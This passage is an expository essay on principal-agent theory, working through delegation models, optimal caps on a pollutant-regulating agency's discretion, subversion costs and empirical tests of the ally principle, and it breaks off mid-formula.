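# How a principal without expertise can control an expert agent when compliance with rules cannot be observed

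## What the principal can and cannot see

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for her, and the agent has aims of his own. Shareholders rely on managers, clients on lawyers, patients on doctors, and legislatures on government agencies. Principals usually turn to agents who know more than they do, and that knowledge makes the agents hard to control. A principal without expertise can write down how she wants the expert to act but may be unable to tell whether he did so.

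A legislature might pass a statute that orders an environmental agency to limit a pollutant in drinking water and requires the limit to be "as strict as the health evidence requires". The agency employs toxicologists and epidemiologists, and the legislature does not. When the agency publishes its limit, every legislator can read the number, but hardly any can judge whether the agency's staff read the evidence properly, or whether the evidence would have allowed a looser limit. The legislature therefore cannot tell whether the agency obeyed the statute.

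### From Weber's dilettante to a model

The German sociologist Max Weber described this position a century ago in his account of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser 2021) notes that his wife Marianne published the book in 1921/22, after his death. Weber held that a political master facing a trained official is a "dilettante" facing an expert, whether the master is a parliament, an elected president or a people who can call referendums. He thought an absolute monarch was if anything worse off, because he depended on his officials alone for information. According to Weber, when Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

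Serfdom is the easier case, though, because anyone could see that the serfs were still serfs. When an agency sets a pollutant limit stricter or looser than the evidence requires, there is no similarly visible sign that it has done so.

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, would not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, traces the idea from Smith to the formal models of the 1970s. In those models, the principal cannot see what the agent does and has to pay him by some imprecise measure, such as profit. The agent is therefore tempted to put his own interests first, a problem economists call moral hazard.

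Political scientists applied the framework to legislatures and bureaus, where hidden knowledge matters at least as much as hidden work. Gailmard (2002), in *Principal Agent Models of Bureaucratic and Public Decision Making*, describes the general case, in which the best public decision depends on information that only the agents hold, and the agents want it used differently. *Theories of Delegation in Political Science*, a survey by Bendor, Glazer and Hammond, covers, among the field's main topics, when a boss should delegate at all and how she can induce a subordinate to report truthfully.

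### State, action, effort and outcome

The complaint that a principal "cannot see what the agent is doing" may refer to any of four things. In each of the everyday cases below, only one of them is hidden.

The state is the set of facts that determine which action is best for the principal. Suppose a motorist watches a mechanic spend all afternoon replacing her gearbox, then drives home in a car that runs. She still does not know the state, which here includes whether the old gearbox was broken and whether replacing a cheap part would have fixed the car.

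The action is what the agent decides to do. For example, a couple orders copper pipes for a bathroom. They know the job calls for copper, they see the plumber work a full day, and they see that the water runs, but they cannot see whether the pipe behind the tiles is copper or plastic.

Effort is the work and care behind the action. A defendant knows the facts of her case and hears the verdict and every argument her lawyer makes in court. She cannot see how many evenings he spent on the file, and she can't reliably judge his effort from the verdict, because lawyers sometimes lose cases they prepared well and win cases they prepared badly.

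The principal may also be unable to see the outcome, meaning what the action finally brings about. A householder may know which of her beams need fireproofing and watch a painter coat them carefully with the right product, but she will learn whether the coating works only if there is a fire.

In the pollutant case, the principal can readily see only the action, which is the limit the agency has to publish. Only the agency's scientists know the state, which is how much harm the pollutant does at each dose. The outcome may take decades to appear, in illnesses that have many other causes.

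A principal can see some of an expert agent's effort, but not all of it. In *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) write that American courts are fairly good at seeing whether an agency followed the required procedure, compiled a detailed record and gave reasonable-sounding answers to objections. Courts are worse at judging whether the science is sound, and they may never see the analysis that staff carry out informally. The White House office that reviews major regulations can assess a cost-benefit study where the costs and benefits are easy to count, but it may do badly with some kinds of environmental harm or with questions of fairness. Overseers try to close these gaps, for instance by hiring their own scientists, but Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson expect uncertainty to persist because hired experts cost money and may themselves need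 controlling.

Much of the economic literature treats action and effort as the same thing. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses one letter for both and calls it "effort". In his Nobel lecture, printed in The Nobel Prizes (2018), Holmström asks his audience not to take that word literally. Treating the two as one does little harm when the agent is a manager whose decisions nobody watches. The distinction matters for a regulator, because anyone can see the limit it sets but not the reading behind it.

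The legislature's problem differs more fundamentally from the standard model of hidden action, in which the principal knows what she wants done. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that if she could see the action and write it into a contract, she could solve the problem by paying enough more for the right action than for any other. The legislature sees the agency's action, but this does not help, because which limit it should reward depends on a state of the world it does not know. In practice, its order therefore leaves the agency free to pick any limit it can defend.

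### Proving and promising

A principal may also see a fact that she cannot prove to a court or other enforcer. Contract theorists call such a fact observable but not verifiable. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has so many potential impurities that purity is hard to define in advance. Ten years into the contract, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. Both sides can see the ash, but the mine may still be within its rights to deliver the coal because the contract did not anticipate the problem. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, make the general point that the parties may be unable to describe possible future circumstances in enough detail for a court to verify later which one occurred.

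"As strict as the health evidence requires" has the same weakness as "pure". A legislator trained in toxicology might see that the agency had given too much weight to a single study on rats, but would find it much harder to convince a judge that the agency had therefore broken the statute.

Some contract theorists, including Jean Tirole, have questioned how much the distinction matters, because a well-designed contract can give two parties who both saw a fact a reason to report it truthfully. Such a contract is of little use to a legislature that has not seen the fact.

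Commitment is the principal's ability to bind herself in advance to a policy she would later like to abandon. It matters because an expert's choice reveals some of what he knows. Suppose the legislature promises to accept whatever limit the agency picks, and knows that the agency is always too strict by the same amount. Once the agency publishes its limit, the legislature can correct for this bias, work out what the evidence was, and will then want to loosen the limit. An agency that expects this will reveal less, so the legislature decides with worse information than if it could bind itself to its promise.

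Delegation is equivalent to a game of advice in which the principal moves first and commits herself to a response to every message the agent might send (Anesi and Seidmann, *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, 2009). The value of this commitment depends on the conflict of interest between principal and agent. Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that a principal prefers handing over the decision to asking for advice, as long as the conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

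Many overseers cannot commit in advance to a standard of review. A court, for example, reviews a regulation after the agency has written it, and Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson point out that such an overseer would like to threaten a tougher standard than it will apply.

### Drift and slack

An agent can fail his principal by wanting the wrong thing or by not trying hard enough. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson call the first problem drift, meaning that the agency pursues policies whose consequences diverge from what the legislature or society wants. They list possible causes, including capture by the regulated industry, officials' career ambitions, the way agencies select their staff, and cognitive bias. The second problem, slack, is insufficient effort, where the agency spends time and money on leisure or other comforts instead of better regulation.

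Differing priorities and neglected research are separate problems, and an agency can have one without the other. An agency of committed environmentalists may read every study and then set a stricter limit than the legislature would have chosen. Another agency may share the legislature's priorities exactly but copy a neighbouring country's limit without reading any studies.

Some political scientists count slack as a form of drift, and American lawyers tend to use "agency slack" for any departure from the principal's wishes, as in Open Casebook's *Who Controls Agency Discretion?*, a teaching text on administrative law. The narrower senses are more useful for choosing a remedy, because a measure that makes an agency work harder may not change its goals.

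### A model to compute with

Comparing means of control quantitatively requires a model, usually a small one that goes back to Holmström's work on delegation in the early 1980s. Anesi and Seidmann describe the model as a prominent tool in the study of how legislatures control agencies.

Put the possible limits on a scale of strictness. Let 0 be the loosest limit that any plausible evidence could justify to the legislature, and 1 the strictest. The state, written s, lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The legislature's best action in state s is simply s. The agency's is s + b, where b is its bias. If the agency sets the limit at a, each side loses the squared distance from its own best action:

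- principal's loss = (a − s)²
- agent's loss = (a − s − b)²

The agency knows the state, s. The legislature knows the size of the bias and the range of possible states, but not which state has occurred. The basic version has no payments between them.

If b = 0.2 and the evidence puts s at 0.5, the legislature would want a limit of 0.5 and the agency wants 0.7. At 0.7 the legislature loses 0.2 squared, or 0.04. At 0.9, twice as far from the limit it would want, it would lose 0.16. Squaring makes large errors much worse than small ones, and it counts a limit that is too strict the same as one that is too loose by the same amount. Both sides want a stricter limit when the evidence is worse. Without that shared interest, the agency's knowledge would be of no use to the legislature.

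The legislature does not know the state, so it has to judge any arrangement by its expected loss, which is the average of the losses over all possible states, each weighted by its probability. This is like averaging the losses from a thousand pollutants of this kind, with evidence spread evenly over the scale.

Two expected losses serve as benchmarks. If the legislature ignores the agency and fixes the limit itself, its best choice is the middle of the scale, 0.5, which is off by as much as 0.5 at the extremes. The expected loss is the average of (0.5 − s)² over all s between 0 and 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the legislature instead lets the agency choose freely, the agency sets the limit at s + b. The limit is always too strict by b, so the expected loss is b², or 0.04 when b = 0.2.

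This comparison is why b = 0.2 is the standard case. At that value, the legislature gains more from the agency's knowledge than it loses from the agency's bias, so it should not cut the agency out, but the bias still does real damage. If b were close to zero, there would be little to control. Once b exceeds about 0.29, the square root of 1/12, the legislature would rather decide without the agency's knowledge than let the agency decide freely. At 0.2, a means of control is worth having only if it brings the expected loss below 0.04, and a perfect one would bring it to zero.

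He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, still call the squared-loss model canonical and interpret the loss as regret, meaning the shortfall from what the principal could have achieved had she known the state. They drop the assumption that she knows how likely each state is. In their example, a headquarters entering an unfamiliar market may have no reliable basis for judging this. Anesi and Seidmann keep the states equally likely but allow only a finite number of them, which changes the form of the best set of permitted actions. Spreading the states evenly over a continuous scale is a convenience, and some exact results depend on it.

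The model deliberately assumes that the agency learns s at no cost, so it includes drift, measured by b, but no slack. The legislature must also be unable to observe the outcome. Otherwise, a legislature that saw a limit of 0.7 and soon afterwards felt a loss of 0.04 could infer that the state was either 0.5 or 0.9, and it would settle on 0.5 because it knows which way the agency leans. The model therefore fits cases like the pollutant, where the harm shows too late or too faintly for anyone to infer the state from it.

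The principal would have complete control if the agent, who prefers s + b, chose s in every state, as she would if she knew what he knows. What must she be able to observe, pay or promise for him to do this?

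## Why a rule about private knowledge becomes a list of permitted actions

Suppose, as in the pollutant case, that the legislature sees the agency's limit but not the state. It does not inspect the agency's files or pay more for one limit than for another. It can punish any breach it can prove, and the punishment is heavy enough that the agency never commits a provable breach. The statute requires the agency to choose s.

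When the state s is 0.5, an agency with a bias of 0.2 publishes the limit it prefers, 0.7, and reports that the evidence supported it. The statute would have required this limit if the state had been 0.7. The legislature cannot tell which state occurred, so it cannot punish the breach.

### Every prescribed action has a defence

The same argument works for any rule, however detailed. Suppose the rule prescribes an action for each state, and let D be the list of all the actions it prescribes. If the agent takes an action in D, the principal has no grounds for punishing him, because she cannot exclude the possibility that the state called for that action. If he takes an action outside D, she knows he broke the rule even though she doesn't know the state, because the rule doesn't prescribe that action in any state.

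She can therefore enforce only that the agent chooses an action in D. Within D, he takes whichever action is closest to the one he prefers. The part of the rule that ties actions to states doesn't affect his choice, so two rules with the same D lead to the same action in every state. The principal might as well drop the rule and give him D as a list of permitted actions, called his permitted set.

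For example, a statute might prescribe a limit of 0.25 for every pollutant with a state s below 0.5, and 0.75 for the rest. If the agency obeyed, the legislature's expected loss would be 0.021. An agency with a bias of 0.2 instead picks whichever limit is closer to s + 0.2, so it applies the 0.75 limit to every pollutant with a state above 0.3. The expected loss is then 0.041, about twice as large, and slightly worse than the 0.04 the legislature would suffer if it gave no instructions. Moving the written threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would make no difference, because the agency ignores the threshold and simply chooses the limit it prefers.

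Asking the agency to report the state does not help either. If the legislature commits to a particular limit for each report, the agency will report whichever state gives it the limit it prefers. A legislature suspicious of strict limits could fine the agency more for stricter ones, but a fine that varies with the action is a form of payment, and there are no payments under the argument's assumptions.

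Holmström posed the problem of choosing the best list in his 1977 Stanford dissertation and in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). Melumad and Shibano solved it in 1991 for equally likely states and a disagreement between principal and agent that may grow or shrink with the state. Alonso and Matouschek treated the problem more generally in *Optimal Delegation* (2008). They showed that when the principal cannot commit to payments that depend on what the agent does, her contracting problem reduces to choosing a set of decisions and letting the agent pick one.

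Much of the later work is about when the best list is a single unbroken range. Kleiner (2025) writes in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* that economists have used the results to explain spending caps for managers, price ceilings set by regulators and maximum tariffs in trade agreements. In each case the principal restricts only the number and leaves the reasons for the decision to the agent.

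### The best cap

The order to choose s permits every limit from 0 to 1, since each is right in some state. It rules out only limits above 1, which no state justifies. In states above 0.8, the agency would prefer a limit above 1 but has to choose 1. This reduces the expected loss from 0.04 under unrestricted choice to 0.0347.

The legislature can do better by striking the strictest limits off the list, even though each of them would be right in some state. Let c be the cap. The agency sets s + b as long as that is below c, and otherwise it sets c, so the cap binds in all states from c − b up to 1. Across those states the cap works like a fixed limit, and with squared losses the best fixed limit is the average of the limits the legislature would want. That average is the midpoint between c − b and 1. The best cap therefore satisfies

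c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b.

Moving the cap slightly also changes the range of states in which it binds. But at the edge of that range, the cap equals the limit the agency would have chosen anyway, so the change in range adds nothing to the calculation.

For b = 0.2 the best cap is 0.8, and it binds in states from 0.6 to 1. Below 0.6 the agency remains free and sets a limit that is too strict by 0.2. In general these free states make up a share 1 − 2b of the total and cost b² each. In the remaining share, 2b, the error runs evenly from b too strict to b too loose, and its average square is b²/3. The expected loss is

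b²(1 − 2b) + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3,

or 0.0293 when b = 0.2.

Setting a minimum for the limit would achieve nothing, since an agency biased towards strictness never wants a limit below b. The table compares the arrangements for four sizes of bias.

| Bias | Unrestricted choice | Rule "choose s" | Best cap | Fixed limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 (cap at 0.9) | 0.083 |
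| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.029 (cap at 0.8) | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.117 | 0.075 (cap at 0.6) | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 (cap at 0.5) | 0.083 |

At b = 0.2, the cap removes only about a quarter of the loss from unrestricted choice. Most of the remaining loss, 0.024 out of 0.0293, comes from states below 0.6, where the cap never binds. The cap also causes some loss itself. When s = 1, both sides want a limit stricter than 0.8, but the statute forbids it. This is one reason real caps often include an escape clause for emergencies. These figures assume the agency obeys the cap, but a sufficiently determined agency might break it and accept the penalty.

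With a bias of 0.4, the legislature would do better to fix the limit itself than to issue the bare rule, but a cap at 0.6 beats both. The cap keeps the agency's knowledge useful well beyond 0.29, the bias at which unrestricted choice stops being worthwhile. At a bias of 0.5, that knowledge is no longer useful. The best cap is then 0.5, and since the agency wants at least 0.5 in every state, it always chooses exactly 0.5, which the legislature could have chosen without the agency's expertise.

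### When the list should have no gaps

A legislature could also forbid limits in the middle of the scale, such as those between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose again that b = 0.2. Just below s = 0.3, the agency would like a limit of almost 0.5 and settles for 0.4, which is too strict by 0.1. Just above s = 0.3, it jumps to 0.6, which is too strict by 0.3. The losses are 0.01 and 0.09, and their average of 0.05 is worse than the 0.04 the legislature would have lost by leaving the agency alone.

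The same thing happens across the whole gap. When all states are equally likely, the gap pushes the agency towards looser limits as often as towards stricter ones. Its average bias stays the same, but the jumps add error, so a gap of width 2h raises the average loss in the affected states by h²/3.

Alonso and Matouschek worked out when a single range is best under squared losses. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, restate the conditions and extend them to other kinds of loss. There is one condition for each end of the range and one for the middle:

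- **Upper end.** The cap equals the principal's average best action over the states in which it binds. In every state higher than the one where it starts to bind, the agent wants at least as much as the principal would want on average in that state and all those above it.
- **Lower end.** The mirror image holds for a floor. An agent who always wants more than the principal does needs no floor.
- **Middle.** A quantity that Alonso and Matouschek call the backward bias must never rise more slowly as the state goes up. To calculate it for a given state, take the difference between what the agent wants there and what the principal wants on average in that state and all lower ones. Then multiply this difference by the probability that the state is no higher than the given one.

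In the worked model, the average state below s is s/2, so the backward bias is s × (s + b − s/2), or s²/2 + bs. This rises at an increasing rate, so the third condition holds. For a constant bias, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk cite a simpler test by Martimort and Semenov, which is sufficient but not necessary. It requires that the likelihood of a state not fall too quickly as the state rises. When b = 0.2, the likelihood can fall by at most about 5 per cent for each 0.01 increase in the state. If it falls faster, a gap in the permitted actions may benefit the legislature, because more of the affected cases lie in the lower half of the gap, where the agency must move towards what the legislature wants.

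In an extreme case, a gap between permitted actions can eliminate the principal's loss. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, considers an agent with a bias of 0.1 and two equally likely states. The principal wants 0.4 in one state and 0.9 in the other, while the agent wants 0.5 and 1. If she permits only 0.4 and 0.9, he picks the action she wants in both states, and her loss is zero. The best cap, at 0.9, lets him choose 0.5 in the lower state and produces an expected loss of 0.005. Jia shows that the two-action list still does better than any cap when states in between are possible but sufficiently rare.

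A gap in the list can also help the principal when the agent is too timid. Suppose all states are equally likely, and an agency would tighten its preferred limit by 0.1 when the evidence worsens, while the legislature would want to tighten it by 0.3. In Melumad and Shibano's case, as Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk report it, the best list contains at most two actions if the principal wants to respond more than twice as strongly as the agent does. The agency then has to choose between a lax limit and a strict one, with nothing in between. Such gaps may also encourage an agent to learn more before choosing.

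Price regulation fits the theory closely. A regulator would like a monopolist to charge its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, but only the firm knows that cost. An order to "price at cost" is therefore a rule about private knowledge, and the firm can defend a high price by claiming a high cost. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk find that a price cap is best when demand falls linearly with price and the distribution of costs has a single peak. If the regulator can force the firm to operate at a loss, the best cap equals the average marginal cost of the firms it constrains, just as the pollutant cap equals the average state in which it binds.

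When the firm may close instead, the regulator has to set the cap higher, because a shutdown loses all the benefit from trade, while a price somewhat above cost loses only part of it. The pollutant model omits this complication because an environmental agency can't normally refuse to regulate and shut down.

### Adding payments to the list

Payments would let the legislature do much more than any list can. Suppose it charges the agency's budget 0.4 for each unit of strictness, in the same units as the agency's own loss, and the agency's bias is still 0.2. The agency now minimises

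(a − s − 0.2)² + 0.4a.

This expression is lowest at a = s. The charge exactly offsets the agency's taste for strictness, so in every state the agency sets the limit that the legislature would have chosen. The average limit is 0.5, so the average charge is 0.2, which the legislature can return as a flat grant. The legislature then has full control at no average cost, without seeing any evidence.

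Gailmard (2008), in *Discretion Rather than Rules*, compares a "menu law", which is a statute that pairs policies with payments, to a plain restriction on the agency's choices. In his model, the best restriction lets the agency choose any policy within a single unbroken range. Menu laws do better than any such restriction if the legislature can use payments freely and keep its promises.

The arithmetic above relies on the agency caring about its budget and the legislature knowing the bias precisely, and even more on the legislature keeping its commitments. Suppose the evidence is mild, at s = 0.3, and the agency sets 0.3. Its charge is 0.12 and its grant is 0.2, so the legislature owes it 0.08. But the legislature already has the loose limit it wanted and can save money by not paying. An agency that expects this will ignore the schedule and go back to choosing s + 0.2. Gailmard shows that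 when the legislature cannot commit itself to honouring the policies and payments on the menu, the best range serves it better than the best menu law still available.

A range also depends on a promise not to correct the agency's limit afterwards, but in practice this promise is probably easier to keep than a promise of money. A majority has to pass a new statute to overturn a limit within the range, whereas it may be able to break a promise of money just by leaving the sum out of the next budget.

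### When the principal cannot say how likely each state is

The best cap depends on how likely each state is, which a legislature facing a new kind of pollutant may not know. He and colleagues therefore judge each arrangement by its loss in the worst state, which guarantees the principal a limit on its loss whatever the true frequencies are.

If the agent's choice from a fixed list responds to the state at all, there is some state in which he gets exactly what he wants and the principal loses b², or one in which she loses even more. If his choice does not respond, the principal has in effect fixed a single action. The best single action is 1/2, which has a worst-case loss of 1/4 at either end of the scale. The lowest worst-case loss that a fixed list can guarantee is therefore the smaller of b² and 1/4. At b = 0.2 that is 0.04, and the cap at 0.8 achieves it, so the legislature gives up nothing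 on this measure by imposing the cap.

He and colleagues show that the principal can improve the guarantee by drawing the list at random. In their example, b = 1/2 and the best fixed list loses 1/4. With probability 1/3, the principal permits only the action 1/4, and with probability 2/3, she permits any action between 1/2 and 1. The agent sees which list was drawn before choosing an action.

| State | Loss if only 1/4 is permitted | Loss if 1/2 to 1 is permitted | Expected loss |
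|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 9/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

The single action works well in low states and badly in high ones, while the range does the opposite. The lottery balances the two, so the expected loss never exceeds 3/16, or about 0.188.

The best possible lottery lowers the figure to about 0.166. Every list in it contains the same low default action, about 0.41 when b = 1/2, and no list includes an action between the default and about 0.59. Most of the agent's discretion lies above that, in a range whose lower and upper limits the principal draws at random. In some draws there is no such range, and the agent has to take the default.

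The gap keeps the agent at the default when the state is low. In the lowest state, he wants 0.5, which is 0.09 above the default of 0.41 and 0.09 below 0.59. If the list contained any action between 0.41 and 0.59, he would abandon the default even in this state, and the principal's loss would rise towards the 0.25 she suffers when he takes his preferred action. As the state rises, so does the action he prefers, and he eventually switches to the upper range, once his preferred action is closer to the floor of that range than to the default.

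He and his colleagues compare this to a dean who lets a department make a standard salary offer to most candidates and approves a substantially higher range for an exceptional one. The department has to decide whether a candidate is good enough to justify the higher range, because it cannot just add a little to each offer.

Besides balancing losses, randomness can reduce the agent's temptation to misreport. With squared losses, the principal's expected loss from a lottery over actions is the squared distance between the average action and her best action, plus the variance, which measures how widely the actions spread around their average. The agent's expected loss has the same form. An agent who wants higher actions is tempted to overstate the state, and the principal can weaken that temptation by attaching more variance to higher average actions. Variance therefore partly replaces the budget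 charge used in the menu law. Unlike the charge, it also hurts the principal, so she stops responding to the agent's information once the loss from the added variance exceeds the benefit of using the information.

McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, find the same trade-off when the bias varies with the state. If the agent wants more than the principal does but they disagree only slightly in low states, the best arrangement may give him exactly what he wants in those states and use lotteries only in higher states. They also show that the principal need not know the exact size of the bias. If she knows only that it lies between zero and some upper bound, the lottery designed for the upper bound still gives the best guarantee.

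These results matter most when the conflict is severe. At b = 0.2, the formula of He and colleagues guarantees 0.0393, against 0.04 for a fixed list, an improvement of about 2 per cent. The guarantee also holds only on average over the principal's own draws. In the example with two lists, a principal who draws the single action 1/4 and then meets the highest state loses 9/16, more than twice the worst loss under the best fixed list. Legislatures are unlikely to accept that risk, and Jia concedes that literal lotteries over legal caps are uncommon, though banks have randomised credit-limit extensions in field experiments.

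Knowing even a little about how likely the states are simplifies the best arrangement. Jia studies a principal who knows the average state but nothing else about the distribution. If the bias is not too large relative to that average, her best arrangement is to draw a cap at random and let the agent choose any action up to it. If she knows the full distribution and it passes the Martimort and Semenov test, a fixed cap is best and randomizing it brings no improvement.

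### Evidence from statutes

Under the best cap in the worked model, the agency's effective discretion runs from b to 1 − b, a width of 1 − 2b. The model therefore predicts that real legislatures will give less discretion to agencies they disagree with more. Political scientists call this the ally principle.

In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran tested whether Congress gives the executive less discretion when the two disagree. They used published summaries of about 250 major US federal laws from the decades after the Second World War. For each law, they calculated the share of main provisions that gave the executive authority to make policy, then reduced that share according to how many kinds of procedural constraint the law contained, such as deadlines and reporting requirements. They treated Congress and the executive as disagreeing when government was divided,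 meaning the president's party did not control Congress. On average, Congress granted less discretion under divided government.

In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan used a simpler measure, the number of words in statutes on the same subject. They reasoned that a longer statute usually leaves fewer choices open. The statutes included labour laws in parliamentary democracies and American state laws on managed care in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In the American states, conflict between the legislature and the governor was associated with longer statutes mainly where legislators had the staff and time to write them.

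Both findings are in the direction the model predicts, but the studies measure the permitted set only indirectly. A long statute may contain many exceptions that widen an agency's choices. A reporting requirement gives the legislature information without restricting any action. Divided government is also a rough proxy for bias, because an agency's staff may disagree with a president of either party. It affects which bills become law, so laws passed under divided government may differ from other laws in subject as well as in discretion. Neither study measures the state, so neither can show whether tighter statutes brought policy closer to what the legislature would have wanted with full knowledge.

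Huber and Shipan's finding about staff and time also bears on the model's assumption that the legislature can set its cap without effort, given the size of the bias and the range of possible states. A part-time legislature with few advisers may distrust an agency as much as a professional one does but be unable to work out which limits to forbid.

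## Breaking the rule or neglecting the work unseen

A cap at 0.8 restrains the agency only if the legislature can detect and punish every limit above it. An agency might get round the cap by publishing a limit of 0.8 and requiring water companies to take their samples where the pollutant is most concentrated, which makes the limit stricter in effect. Gailmard gives the example of an agency that weighs the criteria for awarding grants differently from how the legislature intended. The agency has in effect chosen a policy that nobody authorised, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

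Subversion means that an agent acts outside his permitted set and accepts some penalty for it. For an agency, the penalty may be lawsuits, a smaller budget or lost political goodwill. The agency can reduce the penalty by hiring lawyers to defend its decisions or by rallying interest groups that like the policy.

### A fixed price for breaking the cap

Suppose that subversion adds 0.01 to the agency's loss, however far the agency exceeds the cap. Its bias is still 0.2. When s = 0.65, the agency wants a limit of 0.85. Obeying the cap would add 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, to its loss, so it obeys. When s = 0.75, it wants 0.95. Obeying would add 0.0225, so it accepts the loss of 0.01 and sets 0.95. The agency switches at s = 0.7, where the cap is 0.1 below its preferred limit.

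The legislature's expected loss now has three parts:

- States below 0.6, where the agency is free to be too strict by 0.2, contribute 0.024, as before.
- In states from 0.6 to 0.7, the agency obeys the cap, which contributes 0.0023.
- In states above 0.7, the agency breaks the cap and is again too strict by 0.2. This contributes 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012.

The total is 0.0383, compared with 0.0293 under a cap the agency always obeys and 0.04 with no cap. The option to pay 0.01 therefore removes more than four-fifths of the cap's benefit.

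A legislature that foresaw this would gain nothing by redrawing the cap if the agency's loss from breaking it stayed fixed. Any cap between 0.2 and 1.1 restrains the agency in a band of states 0.1 wide, and the legislature gains the same amount wherever that band lies. The legislature has to increase the agency's loss from breaking the cap instead. If that loss were 0.16, the agency would obey the 0.8 cap in every state, because even when s = 1, it loses only 0.4² = 0.16 by obeying.

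### A price that rises with the breach

Redrawing the cap does help if larger breaches cost the agency more. Gailmard (2002), in *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion*, analyses this case in a model with four steps:

1. The agency learns the state.
2. The legislature decides whether to pay for an investigation, which reveals only whether the state lies in the upper or lower half of the scale.
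3. The legislature sets the range of policies the agency may choose without penalty.
4. The agency chooses any policy it likes. If the policy is outside the range, the agency pays k times the squared distance between the policy and the edge of the range.

A breach might reveal the state to the legislature, but under the model's assumptions the legislature learns it too late to act, for instance after an election.

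Leave the investigation aside for now. An agency that wants more than the cap allows goes part of the way and stops where a further step would cost as much as it is worth. With k = 1, it goes exactly halfway from the cap to the limit it prefers. If the legislature left the cap at 0.8, its expected loss would happen to be 0.0293, the same as with an unbreakable cap. But its best cap is now lower:

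c = 1 − b − 2b/k, which gives 0.4 when b = 0.2 and k = 1.

Under this cap, when s = 0.6 the agency wants 0.8 but chooses 0.6, which is what the legislature would choose. When s = 1 it wants 1.2 but chooses 0.8. The legislature's expected loss is 0.0187, so it does considerably better than it could with a cap that nobody can break.

An unbreakable cap prevents the agency from using what it knows whenever the cap binds. If the agency can break the cap at a cost that rises as its limit gets stricter, the limit still responds to the evidence. Gailmard points out that this cost of subversion affects the agency much as payments tied to its policy would. It resembles the budget charge in a menu law, except that the legislature collects no money.

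This improvement raises the agency's expected loss, including the cost of subversion, from 0.021 under the unbreakable cap at 0.8 to 0.085 under the breakable cap at 0.4. This is why Gailmard concludes that legislatures want subversion to be fairly easy, while agencies want it to be hard. An agency would like to promise never to subvert its limits in exchange for wider ones, but the legislature has no reason to believe that promise.

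With the fixed cost of 0.01, the opposite holds, and the legislature gains whenever the cost of subversion rises, up to the point where the agency always obeys. The conclusion therefore depends on how the cost rises with the size of the breach. Gailmard argues that larger departures are harder to hide and to reconcile with any defensible reading of the statute. That seems right for an agency that expects to defend its policy in court, but less likely for a practice such as the choice of sampling points, where most of the cost may come from concealing the practice at all.

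Easier subversion also narrows the range the legislature grants. The range's width is 1 − 2b − 2b/k, so at b = 0.2 it falls from 0.6 when subversion is impossible to 0.2 when k = 1. It reaches zero at k = 2/3, and Gailmard concludes that below this point the legislature will bypass the agency and make policy itself. He suggests this is one reason Congress relied on citizens' lawsuits to enforce pollution standards in the early 1970s, when many feared that existing agencies were too close to opponents of environmental regulation.

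But this last step relies on the model's definition of zero discretion, in which a range of zero width means that the legislature decides alone, without the agency's expertise. The legislature could instead permit a single limit and let the agency depart from it at some loss to itself. With k = 0.6 and a permitted limit of 0.17, the legislature's expected loss would be about 0.012, compared with 0.083 if it decided alone. The agency would break the statute in every state of the world, though, and a legislature might well refuse to pass a law on that basis.

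### Investigating before delegating

The investigation in the second step gives the legislature some expertise of its own. Suppose that nobody can break the cap and b = 0.2. The best cap is 0.3 if the legislature learns that the state is below 0.5, and 0.8 if it learns that the state is above 0.5. In either case, the range of the agency's effective discretion narrows from 0.6 to 0.1. The legislature's expected loss falls from 0.0293 to 0.0187, so the investigation is worth 0.0107 to it.

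At a bias of 0.1, the same investigation would be worth only 0.0013, an eighth as much. Gailmard identifies this as an addition to the ally principle, because a larger bias also makes the legislature more willing to spend resources on knowledge that lets it tighten the limits further. In his model, an increase in the resources needed to investigate can instead lead the legislature to delegate more.

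He derives some predictions but does not test them. Committees whose members have served for many years should grant agencies less discretion, because long service makes members more expert. Agencies staffed by scientists and engineers should receive more discretion than agencies staffed by lawyers, because few legislators are trained in science and many are trained in law.

### Agencies too incapable to comply

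The agency in Gailmard's model always achieves the policy it aims at, but many real agencies do not. For example, customs officers may let in more goods than a senior official's import quota allows. Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, find that this kind of weakness reduces an agency's incentive to obey as well as its ability.

Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, a companion chapter, models a legislature that writes a permitted range into the statute but sees only the outcome, which is the agency's intended policy plus a random error. The legislature can punish the agency if the outcome falls outside the range. The error can therefore expose an agency that tried to comply to punishment, or allow one that ignored the statute to escape it.

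Consider a simplified version in which detection brings a penalty but leaves the policy in place. Let the expected penalty for a result outside the range be 0.04, and let small errors be more likely than large ones, up to some maximum. However the legislature draws the range, the furthest it can pull the agency's aim away from the policy the agency prefers is

expected penalty / (2 × maximum error).

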